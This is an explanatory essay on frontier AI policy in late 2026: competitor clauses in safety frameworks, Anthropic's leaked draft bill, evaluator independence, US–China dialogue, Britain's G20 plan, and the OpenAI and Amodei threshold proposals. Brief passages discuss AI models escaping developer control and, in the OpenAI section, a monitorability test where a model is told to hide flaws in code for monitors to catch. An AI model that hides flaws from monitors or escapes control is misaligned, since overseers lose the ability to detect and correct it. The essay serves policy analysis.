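Some companies' policies let them loosen their safeguards if a competitor's are weaker. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy said the company might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's model would then add little risk. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a similar clause, but requires the company to announce the change and remain more protective than its competitor.

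In the example, such a clause protects A from being strict alone and losing $1 billion. It could also discourage B from cheating, if B knows that A will soon follow and that its own profit will then fall from $10 billion to $4 billion, less than the $7 billion it had before. But A has to know what B is doing, and each company judges for itself whether a competitor has become careless. With more than two companies, a single careless developer could give all the others an excuse to relax their standards. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, considers Anthropic's clause the right kind of mechanism because it is conditional and public, but points out that it only relaxes the company's commitments.

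In February 2026 Anthropic loosened its policy further. Version 3.0 dropped the promise to pause development if safeguards weren't ready, and Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This is understandable, since a company that pauses alone without a lead may fall behind. But if leading developers are rarely more than a few months apart, Anthropic may seldom have such a lead. The delay in November shows that it can still choose to wait, but that choice is less reliable than a threshold because nobody can count on the company to make it again.

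*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) proposes that when one company's model fails a set of safety tests, that company would pause some of its research and other developers would pause related work. They would resume only after reaching agreed safety thresholds. The company would fall much less far behind its competitors than if it paused alone, but it could still hide a failed test. A government would probably also have to exempt the arrangement from competition law.

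Mengesha proposes a public registry where developers, cloud providers and government agencies would say in advance what they would do in particular emergencies. Companies might also put up bonds, which they would lose if they failed to act. In the example, a bond of more than $3 billion would remove the gain from cheating while a competitor stayed strict, provided someone noticed.

Agreeing on a threshold could make cooperation easier. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which participants preferred to cooperate but stopped when they didn't know at what point a catastrophe would occur. AI developers disagree about where serious danger begins. With even an imperfect common threshold, each company would know what the others regard as a breach.

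### Anthropic's leaked bill

Experts in the OECD survey strongly opposed letting companies set thresholds alone. Companies can also influence thresholds by helping to write the law.

In October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the bill's main provisions. The government could block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and it would have to persuade a federal court.

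The harm figures mirror those in California's law, which uses them to define the risks a company has to plan for. The draft made them part of the conditions the government had to meet before it could act. Experts might estimate that a model has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing an attack that kills a thousand people, which is 100 times the level that British criteria for transporting dangerous substances treat as unacceptable. The Commerce Department might still fail to convince a judge that the attack was imminent.

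The draft also relied on outside evaluators, whom developers could pay as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. Shakeel Hashim of the AI policy publication Transformer objected that evaluators could certify themselves. He considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in July. Charlie Bullock of the legal research institute LawAI expected evaluators to compete by offering the easiest checks at the lowest price.

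Anthropic's draft bill would have overridden some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Anthropic told lawmakers that this part was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Bullock doesn't believe the draft was a mistake, because it was the only federal bill the company had supported. Outsiders can't know what Anthropic intended, but the company had proposed the conditions under which the government could stop its own models.

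The conflict of interest affects good proposals too. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the commercial race when Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion piece, alleges that the outside auditors would come from a network of people close to Anthropic. AI safety is a small field, and many of its researchers have worked for developers or received money from them, so rules on who may audit whom would be useful even if the allegation is wrong.

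An environmental regulator has tested one remedy. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat used to choose and pay their own pollution auditors. In an experiment that Esther Duflo and colleagues published in 2013, the regulator assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and their factories then reduced their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show which mattered most. Rechecking the smoke from a chimney is also easier than rechecking the abilities of an AI model. But the experiment is still much better evidence than a promise that payment won't influence the auditor.

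### Tests that outsiders can't check

A developer usually chooses which tests to run on a model, how much computation to allow and which results to publish. If it reports that a model completes 2% of a set of cyberattacks, a reader can't tell whether the model is weak or the testers gave it poor tools.

A company can also describe its safety rules differently to different audiences. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with California's law and kept its own policy alongside it. He worries that companies could write reports that meet a legal requirement but reveal little.

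Embedded evaluators are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. They could read internal discussions of a worrying result or ask an engineer why a test was dropped. Amodei proposed them in September 2026. Anthropic committed to admitting them, OpenAI matched that commitment, and Anthropic has since begun working with some. According to thezvi, neither company has provided the full access it promised, partly because evaluators would see valuable trade secrets. Confidentiality agreements could help, as could a waiting period before evaluators may join a competitor.

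Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, similar to bank supervision, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Bank supervisors have had trouble staying independent, though. Carmen Segarra, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York examiner assigned to Goldman Sachs, said her superiors pressed her to soften a finding about the bank and dismissed her in 2012 after she refused. The Reserve Bank denied this, and a court dismissed her lawsuit. The NRC, which stations inspectors at nuclear plants, limits how long they can stay at one site to keep them from becoming too close to the staff. AI evaluators may need similar limits.

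Unlike embedded evaluators, auditors examine a company at intervals and report whether it has met particular requirements. An auditor could confirm in July that a company ran all the tests its policy required before a June release, while an embedded evaluator could warn in May that the company was about to skip one. Illinois requires audits of frontier developers, but California's SB 53 only makes developers disclose how much they use outside evaluators. Anthropic's leaked draft covered state laws on outside evaluation, so it might have overridden the Illinois requirement.

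President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. According to news reports, the companies agreed to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Amodei says the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. These terms concern how each company oversees itself and don't set an acceptable level of risk.

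The accord is voluntary and has no legal force of its own, though Trump called it "morally binding". A company that dismissed its auditor would break a promise to the president but wouldn't break the law. Companies that didn't sign, including Amazon, Microsoft and all the Chinese developers, have made no such promise. The accord could still have some indirect legal effect. The US Federal Trade Commission has acted against companies that broke their published privacy promises, so a company that claimed to follow the accord while ignoring it might face a similar case.

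### The cost of taking part

People who can't afford experts have trouble influencing a technical decision even when they are allowed to speak. The Sizewell B nuclear inquiry sat for 340 days, and the British government refused to pay objectors' costs. The electricity board could send lawyers and engineers every day, while many objectors had to rely on volunteers.

Challenging an AI developer could be even harder. To test a company's claim about cyberattacks, a charity would need access to the model without its usual safeguards, a simulated network to attack, and enough computing power to repeat the test many times, and few charities have any of these.

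Governments also differ widely in their capacity to test AI. The American institute that tests AI receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Many smaller countries have no such institute and must rely on tests by developers or other governments.

Other fields pay for participation. Since 2011 the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission has given members of the public, Indigenous groups and non-profit organisations money to prepare for its hearings. Codex, the food standards body, has a trust fund for poorer countries, which at first mainly paid for officials to attend meetings and since 2016 has supported longer projects to build countries' own expertise. A levy on developers could pay for a similar fund for AI, as long as the developers had no say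 in who received the money.

On 30 November 2026 Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, opened the expertise of the country's AI Security Institute to other governments (Prime Minister's Office, *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, 2026). This could give a small country reliable test results much sooner than building its own institute would, but British experts would still choose what to test. A country mainly worried about fraud in its own language might learn a lot about cyberattacks on British companies and little about its own problem.

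### Rivalry between the United States and China

American and Chinese officials worry about some of the same dangers. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article republished by a Geneva security policy centre, lists four concerns that recur in many countries: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, large-scale manipulation, and systems that people can't control. It also finds overlap on three practical measures:

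- **Training compute thresholds.** A Chinese standards framework and an American draft bill single out models trained with around 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure for presuming systemic risk.
- **Testing before release.** A Chinese laboratory's framework requires tests for extreme risks. An American executive order from June created a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days of access.
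- **Incident reports.** New York's law sets a deadline of about 72 hours, and Chinese frameworks require rapid reports of serious incidents.

The article probably overstates how close the two governments are, because a laboratory's policy and a draft bill don't commit either of them. The American testing scheme also explicitly rules out compulsory approval. But the overlap gives negotiators a starting point.

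In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the leaders met again, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (UA.News, *Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*).

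After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that AI should not take major military action autonomously, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). China's state news agency reported that Xi wanted the two countries to cooperate to keep AI under human control. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the military agreement. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had agreed that people should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and the White House put that in writing. The new understanding covers more decisions, but without a written text it is much harder to hold either country to it.

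By early December the talks had produced an incident channel, a plan to compare tests and an unwritten understanding about military AI, but neither government had announced a shared threshold for frontier models.

The United States and China are in a similar position to companies A and B, except that no regulator can fine them. Amodei opposes a pause partly because authoritarian states might build advanced AI first. He also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Chinese officials could easily see a proposal to slow down, combined with those restrictions, as a way to keep China behind.

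Rival countries have made a shared threshold work before. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to test nuclear weapons larger than 150 kilotons underground. American officials later accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit, but they were estimating the size of explosions from distant seismic readings, which also depend on the type of rock. In 1988 each country let the other's scientists measure an explosion at its own test site. The governments then agreed on detailed rules for checking compliance, and the 1974 treaty came into force in 1990.

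American and Chinese specialists could similarly start by testing the same publicly available AI model and comparing results, so neither side would have to reveal its best systems. This would help with disagreements about measurement, but it wouldn't help detect secret models. Outsiders can detect a large nuclear explosion from far away because it shakes the ground, but they might not notice that a country was training an AI model in a data centre.

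Governments can act at home before they settle all this. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that it may be good to start with domestic regulation, although the group's earlier plan put international coordination first. A country that already inspects its own developers would also have people and methods ready when it had to show another country that those developers were complying.

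### The British plan for the G20

Britain wants a broader agreement. Burnham plans to use its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes the United States and China, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI. He set out four aims:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage the risks;
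- AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

These aims are too general to serve as thresholds. The AI Security Institute has promised to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami, and those may be more precise. Burnham acknowledged that the world could not wait until the leaders' summit in November 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. In a letter to him, the institute said there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

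The G20 works by consensus, so one reluctant member could weaken the text, and its agreements aren't legally binding. Trump has said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. Britain could publish the institute's standards anyway and let willing countries adopt them, much as countries can follow Codex standards without every government's support.

### Two proposals on one day

On the day of Burnham's announcement, OpenAI and Amodei also published proposals. Both want developers to show that they have better safeguards before their models become more capable, but they differ on who would be in charge:

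| | OpenAI | Amodei |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Standards shared by developers | Legislation, ideally federal |
| Who sets the thresholds | Left open | A qualified government agency |
| How to measure capability | Perplexity and other tests | Left to the agency |
| Capability levels specified | None | None |
| Who enforces them | Left open | Regulators who can block training, internal use or release |

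In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman propose limiting how far AI may surpass human abilities. The limits could rise as safeguards and human abilities improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before its AI passed each limit. Altman and Brockman argue that people could lose control of even a system that follows human intentions if they no longer understood what it was doing.

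The first threshold would cover monitorability, meaning how reliably a developer can monitor a model's behaviour. For example, a developer might instruct a model to hide a flaw in each of 1,000 pieces of code and require its monitors to find at least 990 of the flaws. The 990 figure is invented, and OpenAI has not proposed one. Monitorability is a sensible place to start because OpenAI has found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, and because many other safeguards depend on noticing when something goes wrong.

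OpenAI wants to measure capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. To calculate it, researchers take the probabilities that the model gave to the words that actually came next, find their geometric mean and divide one by the result. Suppose a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8:

geometric mean = the cube root of (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/8) = 1/4

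perplexity = 1 ÷ 1/4 = 4

The model was about as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. A lower score means better predictions.

Perplexity would make a poor threshold by itself, although it is easy to measure and doesn't require specialists to invent tasks. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that scores are hard to compare between companies, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). One reason is that models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each give the same sentence an overall probability of 1 in 1,048,576. If one divides the sentence into 10 tokens, its perplexity is 4. If the other divides it into 20, its perplexity is 2, although it predicted the sentence no better. Researchers can correct for this by measuring prediction per character, but they also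 have to agree on which text to use.

Pachocki also acknowledges that perplexity misses improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. This is a bigger problem for a safety threshold, because a model could become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity stayed the same. The "other tests", which OpenAI hasn't specified either, would therefore have to detect many of the dangerous changes. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity scores to encourage a common measure, but outsiders can't verify them because they come from its own code.

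Amodei's essay is more specific about law. His five principles are:

1. Developers assess risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
2. Government agencies or licensed outside organisations test the models, and regulators can block those that pose an unacceptable risk.
3. Embedded evaluators work inside every frontier developer.
4. A newly trained model that is much more capable than earlier ones has to wait 60 to 90 days before it can help to build its successors, except in safety work.
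5. Regulators can block a model that passes a capability threshold if its safety has not improved to match.

These principles would correct several faults in the leaked bill. Evaluators would need a licence, and regulators could act before a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei also wants states to still be able to adopt stricter rules and companies to still be liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

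The fourth principle is the only one with a number. Anthropic has already adopted a 14-day wait for its own models, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Even if training took no time, a 14-day wait would allow at most 26 generations of models a year, a 60-day wait six and a 90-day wait four. Developers already release new models every few months, so a wait of 60 to 90 days would mainly prevent a large acceleration and might not slow the present pace much.

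### Too weak, or too kind to large companies?

Several critics think Amodei's principles would allow too much. According to Common Dreams, Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, said AI progress could still accelerate dramatically under them. He may underrate the waiting period, which would stop models from building their successors in quick succession. But the wait wouldn't limit how much each model improved on the last. A developer might also avoid the wait by making a series of small improvements, none of which counts as "much more capable", unless the law required them to be measured together.

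Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project have a more basic objection. They argue that nobody can reliably tell how dangerous a model could become, so approving individual models would give companies an official endorsement while they continued to act dangerously. The British institute's letter supports part of this argument. A regulator could refuse permission whenever the evidence was unclear, but with today's tests that might come close to a ban.

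Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September that would pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules were in place and permanently outlaw AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities. The permanent ban is a red line, since no safeguard would make such a system legal. Officials would not need to judge whether safeguards are good enough, but they would still have to decide when a system had surpassed human abilities, and current models are already far better than people at some tasks and worse at others.

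Other critics fear that strict rules would protect the largest companies. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that big developers can afford many lawyers, so they would write the rules and keep competitors out. He also objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could shut it down.

Le Pogam's argument about the cost of compliance is probably weaker than his argument about influence over the rules. Amodei's law would apply only to frontier developers, so most start-ups wouldn't have to comply. A start-up that wanted to train a frontier model would already have to spend enormous sums on computing, and audits would add relatively little. But an established company could propose a threshold that its own models already satisfy but a newcomer would take a year to meet, and officials who relied on that company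 for technical advice might not notice. An agency could reduce this danger by publishing its reasons for each threshold and consulting specialists with no stake in the result. Companies would also need a way to appeal against a decision to block a model.

Neither proposal was law in early December 2026, and the new Congress was due to convene in January. Bullock, who had criticised the leaked bill, called Amodei's essay very good but predicted that Anthropic would keep opposing strong legislation. He suggested turning the five principles into a strong federal bill and asking Anthropic to say publicly whether it supports the bill.
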